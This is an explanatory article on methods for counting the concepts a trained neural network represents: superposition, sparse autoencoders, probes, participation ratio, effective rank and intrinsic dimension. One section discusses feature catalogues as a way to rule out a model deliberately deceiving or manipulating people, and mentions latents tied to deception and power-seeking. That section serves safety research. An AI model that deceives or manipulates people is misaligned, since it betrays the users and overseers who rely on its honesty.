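# Estimating how many concepts a trained neural network represents

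## What there is to count inside a network

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic steps, arranged in layers, whose numerical settings come from training on data rather than from a programmer. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token and passes it to the next layer. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain what trained networks compute, have good evidence that these lists carry information about recognisable things, such as the language of a passage or the mention of a particular bridge. They want to know how many such things a given network represents.

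Published figures for the number of concepts in a network are large and rough. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) broke down the activity of one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, using a learned "dictionary" of about 34 million entries. A year later, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more. Yet a single layer typically produces only a few thousand numbers per token. These figures measure different quantities, which causes much of the difficulty in estimating how many concepts a network represents.

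### Points, clouds and eigenvalues

For each token, a layer produces a list of d numbers called an activation vector, where d is the layer's width. If d is 2, the vector is a pair of coordinates that can be plotted as a point on graph paper. If d is in the thousands, the vector can't be drawn, but it is still a point in d-dimensional space. Running a million tokens through the network therefore gives a cloud of a million points for each layer.

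The simplest property of a cloud is how it spreads. Suppose a layer has two coordinates, each with a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 5. The coordinates may also move together, so that when one is high the other tends to be high too. Covariance measures this as the average product of the two deviations from their means. Suppose it is 4 here. When plotted, the cloud looks like a tilted cigar, with its long axis along the diagonal (1, 1) and its short axis along (1, −1).

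The numbers form a covariance matrix with rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). Multiplying it by (1, 1) gives (9, 9), which has the same direction and nine times the length, while multiplying it by (1, −1) leaves that vector unchanged. Directions that a matrix stretches without turning are its eigenvectors, and the stretch factors, here 9 and 1, are its eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue of a covariance matrix equals the variance of the cloud along the corresponding eigenvector. So 90% of the total variance of 10 lies along a single line, and the layer could fairly be said to use two directions, but mostly one. The covariance matrix for a layer of width d has d eigenvalues, however many tokens one feeds in.

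### Features as directions

A wide axis of the cloud need not mean anything. To connect geometry to content, researchers rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that an activation vector is a weighted sum of directions, one for each property of the input that the network encodes. The idea comes from early word embeddings, vectors that stand for single words. Taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gave roughly the vector for "queen", as though one direction stood for gender. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, turned this idea into a general claim about neural networks. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 612 papers using the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" by the end of 2025, up from five at the end of 2022. They also note that the word arithmetic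 was less reliable than its fame suggests, since one well-known set of embeddings solved 75% of the analogies on one test but under 30% on a larger one.

In symbols, the hypothesis is x = Az, where x is the activation vector, with d entries, and z lists the values of all M features for the same input. A is a matrix with d rows and M columns, and each column is the direction of one feature. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) uses this form, and its examples of features include whether a text is a question and whether it is about dogs. For the text "Is that a greyhound?", both of those entries in z would be above zero and almost all the others would be zero. The activation vector would then be approximately the question direction times its value plus the dog direction times its value. The number of non-zero entries, k, is small compared with M because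 any one text touches on very few of the things that text can be about.

The features themselves need not be simple. Detecting sarcasm may take many layers of non-linear computation, and only the last step, from feature values to activation vector, has to be a plain sum. The hypothesis may fail in places. In some models, for example, the days of the week lie on a circle rather than each along its own line. The practical difficulty is that a researcher observes only x and has to infer A, z and M from it.

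### More features than dimensions

The number of features, M, can exceed d because a network can give features directions that overlap slightly, which is called superposition. If the directions were all perpendicular, turning one feature up would leave the readings of the others unchanged, but a space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of how two dimensions can represent three features. The feature directions are three arrows of length 1, set 120 degrees apart, and feature values are zero or positive. The reading for a feature is how far the activation vector reaches along that feature's arrow. If only feature 1 is on, at strength 1, the reading along its own arrow is 1 and the reading along each of the other two is −½. Those two false readings are interference.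 A ReLU, one of the standard non-linear steps in neural networks, replaces every negative reading with zero, which leaves exactly the correct values of 1, 0 and 0.

The layer can represent the third feature with little error if features are rare enough that they seldom occur together. When features 1 and 2 are both on at strength 1, the readings are ½, ½ and −1, so both features show up at half strength. When all three are on, the arrows cancel and the activation vector is zero, just as it is for an input with no features, so no method of reading the vector can distinguish the two cases.

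Elhage and colleagues tested whether training would produce arrangements like this on its own. They trained small networks to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were on most of the time, the network represented the two most important in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was off 80% of the time, the network represented four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

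Language looks like a favourable case. Elhage and colleagues note that language models can identify modestly famous people, including some of the paper's authors, whose names presumably appear less than once in a million tokens. High-dimensional spaces also have room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than perpendicular ones, though how many features a layer can hold depends on k and on how the network has to read them.

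Still, these were toy networks, and the same researchers called it very unclear what carries over to real ones. The classic sign of superposition in large models is that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. This is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Shi and colleagues explain, perpendicular features produce the same mixed neurons if their directions don't line up with the neuron axes.

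### Three counts that go by one name

M is a clear enough idea, but people who report "the number of concepts" have usually measured something else. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by the interpretability researcher Lewis Smith, contains an example that shows this when extended slightly. In the extended version, a layer represents coloured shapes, each of which is red, blue or green and is a circle, a triangle or a square. The layer has one direction for each colour and one for each shape, all six perpendicular. Every input turns on one colour and one shape, so M is 6 and k is 2.

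Counting the directions along which activations vary gives four. Every input has exactly one colour, so any two of the colour values determine the third, and the same is true of the shapes. If all nine combinations are equally common, the covariance matrix has four equal eigenvalues and two that are zero. The three-spoked example also gives an undercount, but there it is because the cloud has only two dimensions and therefore only two eigenvalues, which don't reveal the third feature. No method that returns at most d directions can count more than d features, which is why researchers who believe in superposition turned to dictionaries.

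Researchers usually build a dictionary with a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network trained on activation vectors from the model. Its first half multiplies each vector by learned weights and applies a ReLU, which yields m numbers, with m much larger than d. Its second half multiplies each of those numbers by a learned direction and adds the results to rebuild the original vector. Training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt vector plus a penalty on the total size of the m numbers, and the penalty drives most of them to zero. Each of the m entries is called a latent. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the rebuilt vectors accounted for at least 65% of the variance. One latent in the largest dictionary responded to the Golden Gate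 Bridge in both pictures and text, although the dictionary was trained only on text.

But the researchers choose m before training, so the size of a dictionary does not measure M. About 65% of the latents in that largest dictionary never activated on a sample of ten million tokens. A further problem is that dictionaries of different sizes can rebuild the same activations perfectly. For the coloured shapes, a dictionary of six latents does this with two active at a time, and a dictionary of nine, one for each combination such as "red circle", does it with one active at a time. The penalty is lower with nine, because two active latents of strength 1 add up to 2, while a single arrow reaching the same point adds only its length, the square root of 2, or about 1.41. Smith worries that ever larger dictionaries will memorise combinations in this way.

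Another approach is to list properties that people care about and test for each one with a linear probe. Researchers label a set of inputs by whether each has the property, fit a weighted sum of the d activations to predict the label, and check it on inputs held back from the fitting. The count is the number of properties that pass. On the coloured shapes, "red", "red circle" and "has corners" would all pass, so the total depends on how many properties the tester thinks of.

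A concept is a property of inputs that a person can name. A feature is a property that the network encodes in its activations, whether or not anyone has a name for it. For example, Elhage and colleagues suggest that AlphaFold, the protein-folding system, may rely on some chemical structure that humans don't yet recognise.

A linear probe can also read a concept from a layer that may have no feature for it, so passing a probe test doesn't show that the network has such a feature. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) describes an image classifier in which one layer detects snouts, fur and eyes, and the next detects dog heads. A linear probe on the earlier layer will predict "dog head" very well from those parts, even though that layer arguably has no dog-head feature yet.

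A poor probe score can also mislead if the tester has picked the wrong concept. Lee and colleagues recount the case of a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece scored between 62% and 75%, while probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%. The network represented the board relative to the player about to move, which the researchers had not thought to test at first.

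### Counting in order to rule something out

Much of the interest in these counts comes from AI safety. Elhage and colleagues wanted to be confident that a model would never deliberately deceive or manipulate people, and thought a complete list of its features would be the most promising tool. Such a list would, in some sense, let people check everything the network could do, whereas ordinary testing covers only the inputs someone tried. Olah describes the same hope and calls it vague and highly speculative.

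Such a list can rule things out only if we know it is complete, which is why M matters. If researchers knew that a layer had exactly ten million features, and had examined all of them without finding any related to deception, they would have strong evidence that the layer has no such feature. Without knowing M, the same search would show only that there were none among the features they examined.

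Finding features also leaves open questions about what a network can do and will do. Templeton and colleagues found latents related to deception, power-seeking and bioweapons, but warned against reading much into them, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. Smith doubts that even a full catalogue of features would describe everything a network can do. For example, a chess program might use many small heuristics to move its knights correctly, without any direction that represents the rule.

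Failure to find a feature is even harder to interpret. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah writes that a dictionary with 13 million resolved features had entries for some San Francisco neighbourhoods but not for the city's small coffee shops, which Claude could nonetheless discuss. Probes can also miss features that are present. Shi and colleagues analyse a layer whose single dimension stores two features in opposite directions, one positive and one negative. The best linear probe explains only half the variance of either feature, no matter how rare the features are. Adding a ReLU after the linear readout raises this to about 99% if each feature is independently active 1% of the time.

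A reader concerned with safety who is told that a model lacks a concept such as "the user intends harm" needs to ask whether any count of directions, latents or successful probes could show that the concept is absent, or only that researchers haven't found it.

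## Effective rank and participation ratio

The simplest way to estimate how many concepts a layer represents is to measure how many directions its activations spread across. Researchers run many inputs through the network, compute the covariance matrix of the layer's activation vectors, and reduce its eigenvalues to a single count of directions. This requires no labels or extra training. However, the count depends so much on the formula and on the number and choice of inputs that published counts are seldom comparable.

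### From eigenvalues to a count

Suppose a researcher collects n activation vectors from a layer of width d and stacks them as rows in an n × d table. The researcher centres the table by subtracting each column's mean, then computes the covariance matrix and its eigenvalues, λ₁ to λ_d, one for each of the data's d perpendicular axes. Dividing each eigenvalue by the sum of all the eigenvalues gives shares, p₁ to p_d, that add up to 1.

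The participation ratio is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. In terms of the raw eigenvalues, this is (λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²). Effective rank is e^H, where H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p_d ln p_d) is the entropy of the shares, a measure of how evenly the variance is distributed. The third count, a cutoff, is the number of axes, taken from the largest variance down, needed to account for 99% of the total variance. Statisticians call these axes principal components.

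Suppose a layer, invented for this example, has non-zero eigenvalues of 50, 25, 12, 6, 3, 2, 1 and 1. They sum to 100, so each eigenvalue is also its percentage share of the variance. As fractions, the squared shares sum to 0.332, which gives a participation ratio of 3.0. The entropy of the shares is 1.392, which gives an effective rank of 4.0. The cumulative variance is 50, 75, 87, 93, 96, 98 and 99%, so reaching 99% takes seven components. All three counts are correct, and they differ because the measures are defined differently.

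The participation ratio is lower than the effective rank because squaring the eigenvalues' shares of variance gives small ones less weight. The last four directions hold 7% of the variance, but they contribute less than half a percent of the sum of squares used in the participation ratio and about a fifth of the entropy used in the effective rank. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) derives from Jensen's inequality that the participation ratio never exceeds the effective rank computed from the same shares. The two are equal when all the non-zero eigenvalues are equal.

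Both are Hill numbers, a family of counts that ecologists use to count species in a sample. The Hill number of order s is the sum of the shares, each raised to the power s, with that sum then raised to the power 1/(1 − s). Order 2 is the participation ratio, the limit at order 1 is the effective rank, and order 0 is the number of non-zero eigenvalues. *Optimal Estimation of Schatten Norms of a rectangular Matrix* (2021) points out that small values matter more at lower orders.

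Effective rank also depends on which matrix is used, and papers don't always make this choice obvious. Roy and Vetterli's *The Effective Rank* (2007), which introduced the entropy formula, defines it on a matrix's singular values. For the covariance matrix, these are the eigenvalues, which give the 4.0 above. For the centred table of activations, they are proportional to the square roots of those eigenvalues, and so to standard deviations instead of variances. Taking square roots narrows the gap between large and small values, so the same eight directions give an effective rank of 6.4.

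These differences matter more in a layer with a long tail of low-variance directions than with only eight directions. For example, one direction might hold half the variance while another 1,000 share the other half equally.

| Count | Eight directions | One large direction and 1,000 small ones |
|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Effective rank from variances | 4.0 | 63 |
| Effective rank from standard deviations | 6.4 | 928 |
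| Components for 99% of variance | 7 | 981 |
| Non-zero eigenvalues | 8 | 1,001 |

So a researcher could correctly describe the second layer as using either four dimensions or 93% of its available dimensions.

Centring also affects the participation ratio. Suppose the mean of the cloud of eight directions is at a squared distance of 900 from the origin, along an axis perpendicular to the other eight. Without centring, that offset acts as a ninth eigenvalue of 900 and lowers the participation ratio from 3.0 to 1.2, even though it is the same for every input and so doesn't reflect any difference between inputs.

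Some researchers use the name for a different quantity. *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) applies the participation-ratio formula to each neuron's total squared activation instead of to eigenvalues. This is a sensible way to check whether a few neurons with extreme values dominate a layer, but it ignores correlations between neurons. In the cigar-shaped cloud from the previous section, both neurons have a variance of 5, so the neuron version gives 2 (if the cloud is centred), while the eigenvalues of 9 and 1 give 1.2.

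### What the counts leave out

None of these counts can exceed d, the number of eigenvalues, or n − 1, where n is the number of inputs. With 500 inputs, for example, no count can exceed 499. Centred vectors add up to zero, so the last one follows from the others, and n of them span at most n − 1 directions. At most n − 1 eigenvalues are therefore non-zero. Roy and Vetterli proved that effective rank always lies between 1 and the ordinary rank, which is the number of non-zero singular values. The participation ratio has the same upper limit, and so does the 99% cutoff, because the non-zero eigenvalues together account for all the variance.

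Rare features barely change these measures, even when the measures are well below their ceiling. Suppose the largest of the eight directions comes from a feature that is on half the time, and we add a ninth, perpendicular feature that is just as strong when on but is on for only one token in 10,000. The variance of an on-off feature is proportional to q(1 − q), where q is the fraction of tokens on which it is on, so the new eigenvalue is 0.02, compared with 50 for the common feature. The participation ratio rises from 3.012 to 3.013 and the effective rank from 4.023 to 4.029, while the 99% cutoff excludes the new direction. A concept such as "the user intends harm" could easily be that rare in ordinary text.

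The counts also ignore the size of the cloud, since doubling every activation leaves the shares unchanged. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, for example, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 language models for metaphors on twelve topics and turned each answer into a vector with a separate text-embedding model. Answers about time were among the most alike, but by effective rank and participation ratio, time ranked 11th and 12th of the twelve topics, from least to most diverse. Most answers compared time to a river, and the small scatter around that cluster was spread across many directions.

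### Results on language models

Most language models are transformers. In each layer, an attention block moves information between tokens, and a second block, the MLP, processes each token separately. Both add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream, which carries information from layer to layer.

In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) studied the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with a width of 4,096. They collected ten million activation vectors from each, left out the rare vectors of extreme length, and computed effective rank from singular values. The effective rank was about 90% of the width for the residual stream and MLP outputs but only about 60% for the attention outputs. They found the same pattern in other model families and on other datasets.

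A test that doesn't depend on the entropy formula supports this. It replaced the activations with versions rebuilt from only the largest components, and measured how much of the model's ability to predict text came back. Recovering 99% of the ability lost by removing the activations took 39.1% of the dimensions for attention outputs and 96.9% for the residual stream. The small directions in the residual stream are therefore not just noise, since the model's predictions get worse without them.

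In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained models the size of GPT-2 small, with a width of 768. The participation ratio of the residual stream fell to roughly ten in the middle layers and rose to seventy or more at the last one, or about 1% to 10% of the width, compared with Wang and colleagues' 90%. The models differ in size and training, so some of the gap may be real. But a single spectrum with a few dominant directions and a long tail can produce both kinds of figure, as the invented layer with 1,001 directions shows. The participation ratio of ten mostly reflects how strongly a few directions dominate, and the 90% reflects how many directions have appreciable spread, so neither is a count of concepts.

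### Correcting for too few inputs

The number of inputs affects the count well before it reaches the hard ceiling of n − 1. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, worked out the size of this effect for the participation ratio. Much of their work concerns brain recordings, where an experimenter can show an animal only so many pictures and can record only some of its neurons. With P inputs and Q recorded neurons, the naive participation ratio, computed straight from the data, follows approximately

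1/naive = 1/P + 1/Q + 1/true

where "true" is the value for unlimited inputs and neurons.

The 1/P term comes from pairing each input with itself. If all the centred activation vectors have the same length, then 1 divided by the participation ratio equals the average squared cosine over all pairs of inputs. Perpendicular vectors have a cosine of 0, and a typical pair comes closer to perpendicular as the cloud fills more directions, so the average shrinks. But P of the P² pairs match an input with itself and have a cosine of 1, so they add 1/P to the average however many directions the cloud fills. Neurons paired with themselves add 1/Q in the same way.

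For example, with 1,000 inputs, 4,096 neurons and a true participation ratio of 500, the three terms are 0.001, 0.000244 and 0.002. They add up to 0.003244, so the naive participation ratio is about 308, nearly 40% too low.

The bias also shrinks real differences. Suppose a researcher records every neuron, so that the 1/Q term drops out, but has only 483 inputs. Two layers with true values of 300 and 3,000 would then be estimated at about 185 and 416, so a tenfold difference would appear to be little more than twofold.

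The rule is an approximation for large P, Q and true values, and it assumes that all inputs produce activations of similar overall size. When some inputs produce much larger activations than others, Chun and colleagues show that P must be multiplied by the effective fraction of inputs that dominate. If that fraction is a tenth, 1,000 inputs distort the count as much as 100 inputs with activations of similar size would. The derivation also assumes independent inputs, but neighbouring tokens from one document are related, so a million tokens from a few long documents may be equivalent to far fewer independent inputs.

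Chun and colleagues' correction leaves out the self-pairs. The numerator and denominator of the participation ratio are both averages of products of activations, with each activation labelled by its input and neuron. The correction averages only over products in which all the inputs differ and all the neurons differ. Centring complicates this, because the mean subtracted from each vector includes that vector. Some terms in the formula therefore involve four inputs at once, so the method needs at least four inputs. To avoid slow loops, the software adds up all the products and then subtracts those with coinciding labels. In the simplest case, the sum over i ≠ j equals the sum over all i and j minus the sum over i = j.

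After this correction, the numerator and denominator of the participation ratio are each unbiased. Their ratio still has a small bias, because dividing one unbiased estimate by another doesn't give an exactly unbiased result. In a simulation with a true dimension of 50, the corrected estimate stayed close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes.

For a language model, correcting for the limited number of inputs accounts for nearly all of the improvement, because a researcher can record every neuron in a layer. (If the question is about those 4,096 neurons alone, the target in the worked example is about 446, not 500, since the 1/Q term is then part of the answer.) Chun and colleagues tested this on a Llama 3 model with 483 sentences in each of nine languages, using the activation vector of each sentence's last token. When they repeated the estimate with fewer sentences, correcting for inputs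 alone worked as well as the full method, while correcting for neurons alone did as badly as the naive formula.

They also compared layers using only a tenth of the sentences. The naive figures were much too low, but they kept the overall shape, rising towards the middle layers and then falling, so they may be enough for a rough comparison of layers. The corrected figures showed finer differences that were not visible in the naive ones. Oskin found roughly the opposite shape, with a dip in the middle and a peak at the end. The two studies used different models and different kinds of input. Sample size can't explain the disagreement, because the correction didn't reverse the shape. A claim that "dimension peaks in the middle of the network" should therefore specify the model and the inputs.

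### Rank and what a network has learned

Even an accurate count may not measure how much a network has learned. In one experiment, a higher rank went with poorer knowledge. *Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) simulated two simple agents, each in one of five hidden states. At every step, an agent emits one of three symbols, which gives a noisy clue to its state and influences the other agent's next state. The researchers trained small transformers, with a width of 120, to predict the stream of symbols. Some received both agents' symbols, while others received only one agent's.

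To predict well, a network has to track how likely each hidden state is. If it receives both streams, it has each agent's input and can track the two agents separately, using 5 probabilities for one and 15 for the other (the second agent needs more because its states include a pending symbol). If one stream is missing, the probabilities for one agent depend on the state of the other, so the network has to track all 75 combinations. In both cases the probabilities don't vary freely, so ideal predictions require fewer dimensions than there are probabilities, about 8 with both streams and roughly 20 with one.

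The trained networks followed the same pattern. Ehrlich and colleagues counted the principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance. They call this count effective rank, though it uses a variance cutoff rather than the entropy formula. Networks that received both streams needed 16 components on average, while those that received only one needed 28 or 27, depending on which agent was missing. The researchers repeated the experiment with five versions of the agents, and the network with less information had the higher rank in all ten comparisons. All the networks predicted about as well as possible from the symbols they received, so poor training doesn't explain the difference.

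The effect also appears at a cutoff of 99% of the variance, but at 80% the averages are 5.8, 6.4 and 6.2, and the direction of the difference varies from one version to the next. The networks are also tiny and were trained on artificial data, but one clear counterexample is enough to refute a general rule that more directions mean more knowledge.

Ratzon and Barak (2025) found something similar in *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning*. Their networks received a position in a row of places and a step to the left or right, and had to output the resulting position. Each place had its own input unit, so the input didn't show which places were neighbours. When training included only short steps, the activations in the last hidden layer had no clear arrangement. When steps could cover up to half the row, the activations collapsed onto a line that matched the order of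 the places. The participation ratio also fell, so the networks that had recovered the task's structure used fewer dimensions.

Performance can also stay the same while the count changes. Oskin trained some models with pressure on every layer to point towards the model's final output, which cut the participation ratio in the earlier part of the network from about 25 to 14. In other models, Oskin inserted a fixed rotation between two layers, which roughly doubled the ratio. Both kinds of model did about as well as the originals on a fairly narrow set of tests. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) reports a milder version of this result from a survey of 108 small language models. The effective rank of the final weight matrix, which turns activations into scores for the next token, helped to predict performance but did not determine it.

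### Comparisons under one protocol

Spread-based counts work much better for comparison, if the formula, the inputs and the number of inputs stay fixed. They are particularly good for detecting failed training runs. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports results for several copies of a model with a width of 768, trained from different random starting points. In the copies that trained properly, the participation ratio averaged between 98 and 107 over the first five layers. In the failed copies it averaged between 30 and 46, and two of them collapsed at a single layer, one to about two directions and the other to about one. Oskin also uses the final layer's participation ratio to detect failed training, because a collapsed model's training loss can look normal.

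The failed copies also scored higher on a measure of how well the researchers could predict a layer's contents, at 41% to 49% compared with 34% to 38% for the healthy copies. A collapsed layer varies less, so its contents are easier to predict. Comparisons of how interpretable two models are can therefore be misleading unless researchers check the models' participation ratios first.

The counts can also help with building dictionaries. Wang and colleagues found that layers with a lower effective rank produced more "dead" latents, which never activate. They suspected that many latents were starting in directions where the activations hardly vary. When they started the latents in the subspace where the activations vary most, and switched to an optimiser designed for sparse updates, the share of dead latents in a dictionary of one million fell from 87% to below 1%.

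A count is also informative when a theory predicts a specific value for it. In another experiment, Ehrlich and colleagues linked between two and five agents in a ring, each passing its symbols to the next. If a network tracks the agents separately, the number of dimensions it needs grows in proportion to the number of agents. If it tracks their combinations, the dimensions multiply with each added agent. Tracking combinations of three, four and five agents would have taken 19, 52 and 124 components to reach 95% of the variance, but the trained networks stayed within one component of the prediction for separate tracking. The count could distinguish between these hypotheses because the researchers had built the process themselves and could calculate what each one implied, which nobody can do for a commercial language model.

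## Intrinsic dimension estimators

The participation ratio and effective rank measure how many directions a whole cloud of activation vectors spreads across. Intrinsic dimension (ID) is the number of coordinates needed to describe the points near a typical point in the cloud, and it can be smaller. For example, a sheet of paper rolled into a loose spiral, like a Swiss roll, extends in three dimensions, so its covariance matrix has three non-zero eigenvalues. But its ID is two, because the distance along the sheet and the distance across it are enough to locate any point. The ID would still be two if someone crumpled the sheet into a space of 4,096 dimensions.

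### The ratio of two distances

Estimators of intrinsic dimension (ID) use the fact that the number of neighbours within a distance r grows in proportion to r^ID. Doubling the distance doubles the number of neighbours on a line, quadruples it on a sheet, and multiplies it by eight in a solid. *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduces TwoNN, a method based on this scaling that needs only the distances from each point to its nearest neighbour, r₁, and its second-nearest, r₂.

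Let μ be the ratio r₂/r₁, and draw a ball around the point that just reaches the second neighbour. The only other point inside is the first neighbour. If points are spread evenly at this scale, the first neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball. The ratio exceeds some value μ when the first neighbour falls inside a smaller ball of radius r₂/μ, which fills a fraction (1/μ)^ID of the larger one. The chance of a larger ratio is therefore μ^(−ID), and the share of points with a ratio of μ or less is

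F(μ) = 1 − μ^(−ID)

The ratio of a point's distance to its second-nearest neighbour to its distance to its nearest does not depend on the density of points. Density can therefore vary across the cloud, as long as it is roughly constant within each small ball. Half of all ratios should exceed 2^(1/ID), where ID is the intrinsic dimension. This threshold is 1.41 on a sheet but only 1.035 in 20 dimensions, because a point's two nearest neighbours are almost equally far away in a space with many dimensions.

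Rearranging the formula gives −ln(1 − F) = ID × ln μ, the equation of a straight line with slope ID. Facco and colleagues sort the ratios, estimate F for each one from its rank, plot −ln(1 − F) against ln μ, and take the slope of the best-fitting line through the origin as the ID. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) gives a shortcut for n points, which is to divide n − 1 by the sum of their ln μ values.

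Suppose five points have ratios of 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.7 and 2.5. The logarithms add up to 2.06, so the shortcut gives an ID of 4/2.06, or 1.9. The line-fitting method gives 2.9 after dropping the largest ratio, for which the left side is infinite. If the ratios are instead 1.01, 1.02, 1.03, 1.05 and 1.09, the logarithms add up to 0.194 and the shortcut gives an ID of 20.6. Five points are far too few in practice. If the ratios are independent, the standard error of the shortcut is about ID/√(n − 2), which is 58% of the ID with five points and 1% with 10,000. With 2,500 points on a Swiss roll, Facco and colleagues obtained an ID of 2.01.

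### Larger neighbourhoods

In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension* (2004), Levina and Bickel derived a similar estimator that uses more neighbours. For each data point, it divides the distance to, say, the tenth neighbour by the distance to each of the nine nearer ones, averages the logarithms of these nine ratios, and takes the reciprocal of that average. Levina and Bickel then averaged the results over all the points and over every choice from the tenth neighbour to the twentieth. They tested the estimator on pictures of an artificial face, which were 64 pixels square and so were points in 4,096 dimensions. Only the lighting and the face's horizontal and vertical orientation varied. The estimate was 4.3, which they considered reasonable because flat pictures of a turning head vary in more complicated ways than the head itself.

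Using more neighbours also helps with noise. Denti and colleagues placed 5,000 points along a curve in three-dimensional space and then added random noise. The curve has an intrinsic dimension of 1, but TwoNN estimated 2.99 because, at the distance of the two nearest neighbours, the noise had turned the curve into something like a solid tube.

Noise can inflate the estimate more as the sample grows. Facco and colleagues scattered 50,000 points on a flat plane and added slight noise in 20 other directions. When they ran TwoNN on random subsets of about 1,000 points, the estimate stayed at 2. In larger subsets, neighbouring points were closer together, so the noise was no longer small compared with the distances between them, and the estimate rose. They therefore recommend repeating the measurement at several subset sizes and looking for a plateau. On this view, the useful figure is the number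 of "soft" directions, in which the data vary appreciably. For example, a molecule of N atoms can in principle move in 3N directions, but most of those movements are tiny.

Denti and colleagues' own estimator, GRIDE, looks for the plateau without throwing points away. It compares the distance to a point's j-th neighbour with the distance to its 2j-th, for example the 16th with the 32nd. For evenly spread points, the probability density of this ratio is

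f(μ) = ID (μ^ID − 1)^(j−1) / [B(j, j) μ^((2j−1)ID + 1)]

where B is the Beta function, a standard normalising constant. When j is 1, this is the TwoNN formula again. For larger j there is no shortcut, so software searches for the ID that best fits the observed ratios. Researchers repeat this for j = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and report the ID from a range where it hardly changes.

Choosing the range involves judgement. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) uses a separate scale for each model. In the speech model WavLM, the plateau moves between layers, so the paper uses one scale for the first third of the layers and a smaller one for the rest. The early and late parts of WavLM's profile therefore come from neighbourhoods of different sizes.

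### How the assumptions fail

These estimators assume that points are evenly spread within each neighbourhood. A cloud with a few very distant points breaks this assumption, because an outlier's second neighbour may be much farther away than its first. Facco and colleagues built such a cloud in 20 dimensions, and TwoNN estimated its dimension as 6.05. After they discarded the 10% of points with the largest ratios of second-neighbour to first-neighbour distance, the estimate rose to 22.16. The same trimming barely changed the results on data that fit the assumption better, so they adopted it as standard.

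The estimators also need enough points for nearest neighbours to be close together, which becomes impossible as the dimension rises. Halving the typical distance between neighbours takes 2^ID times as many points, which is four times as many on a two-dimensional sheet and about a million times as many in 20 dimensions. In a realistic sample from a high-dimensional cloud, the local neighbourhood covers much of the cloud, including its edges and changes in density, so the estimate is too low. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) tested TwoNN and the maximum-likelihood estimator on simulated data of known dimension and found that the shortfall grew drastically as the true dimension increased.

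Levina and Bickel knew of this bias but expected it to matter little, since people mostly want to reduce the dimension of data whose ID is low. Their reasoning doesn't apply to a network layer whose ID is unknown, because an estimate of 20 could mean that the ID is 20 or that it is much higher and there were too few samples.

### The profile across layers

The first large studies of ID in transformers were mainly of protein and image models. *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues, 2023) applied TwoNN to protein models with 35 million to 3 billion parameters. The ID rose in the first third of the layers to a peak of about 20 in the smallest model and 32 in the largest, fell to between 5 and 7 for many layers, and rose again in the last layers. Image models also had an early peak, of 25 to 32.

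The main study of language models is *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024). It compared five models (OPT, Llama 3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral), each with between 6.5 and 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and a width of 4,096. The researchers drew 50,000 sequences of 20 tokens from each of three collections of text (books, Wikipedia articles and a broad mixture called the Pile) and divided them into samples of 10,000. They recorded the activation vector of each sequence's last token, the only one that can carry information about the whole sequence, and applied GRIDE at a scale they chose by looking for a plateau in the dimension estimates.

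In every model, the intrinsic dimension (ID) was on the order of ten, hundreds of times smaller than the width. It was highest in the middle of the network. In most models, the high-ID phase began around layer 6 or 7 and was largely over by layer 20, while in OPT it ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. A second, usually smaller peak appeared near the end of the network.

Cheng and colleagues then shuffled the tokens in each collection, which kept the frequency of every word but destroyed grammar and meaning. The ID stayed low in all layers. In saved copies of Pythia, the ID grew and the peak became sharper as training went on. Neither result would be likely if the peak came only from the architecture or the vocabulary.

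Around the onset of the peak, probes of the activations became worse at recovering the length of the input. Probes for whether a sentence was grammatical or made sense reached roughly their best accuracy within the peak. Across the 15 combinations of model and text collection, models that predicted text better tended to reach the peak earlier (a rank correlation of 0.65 between prediction error and the peak's starting layer). They also tended to have higher peaks, but that correlation was weaker (−0.46) and could be due to chance.

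Valeriani and colleagues had instead found the most meaningful representations in the layers after the peak, where ID is low. Their methods differed from the other group's. They averaged the vectors of all the tokens in a sequence and tested for meaning by checking whether neighbours belonged to the same category. A high ID therefore does not reliably indicate richer content.

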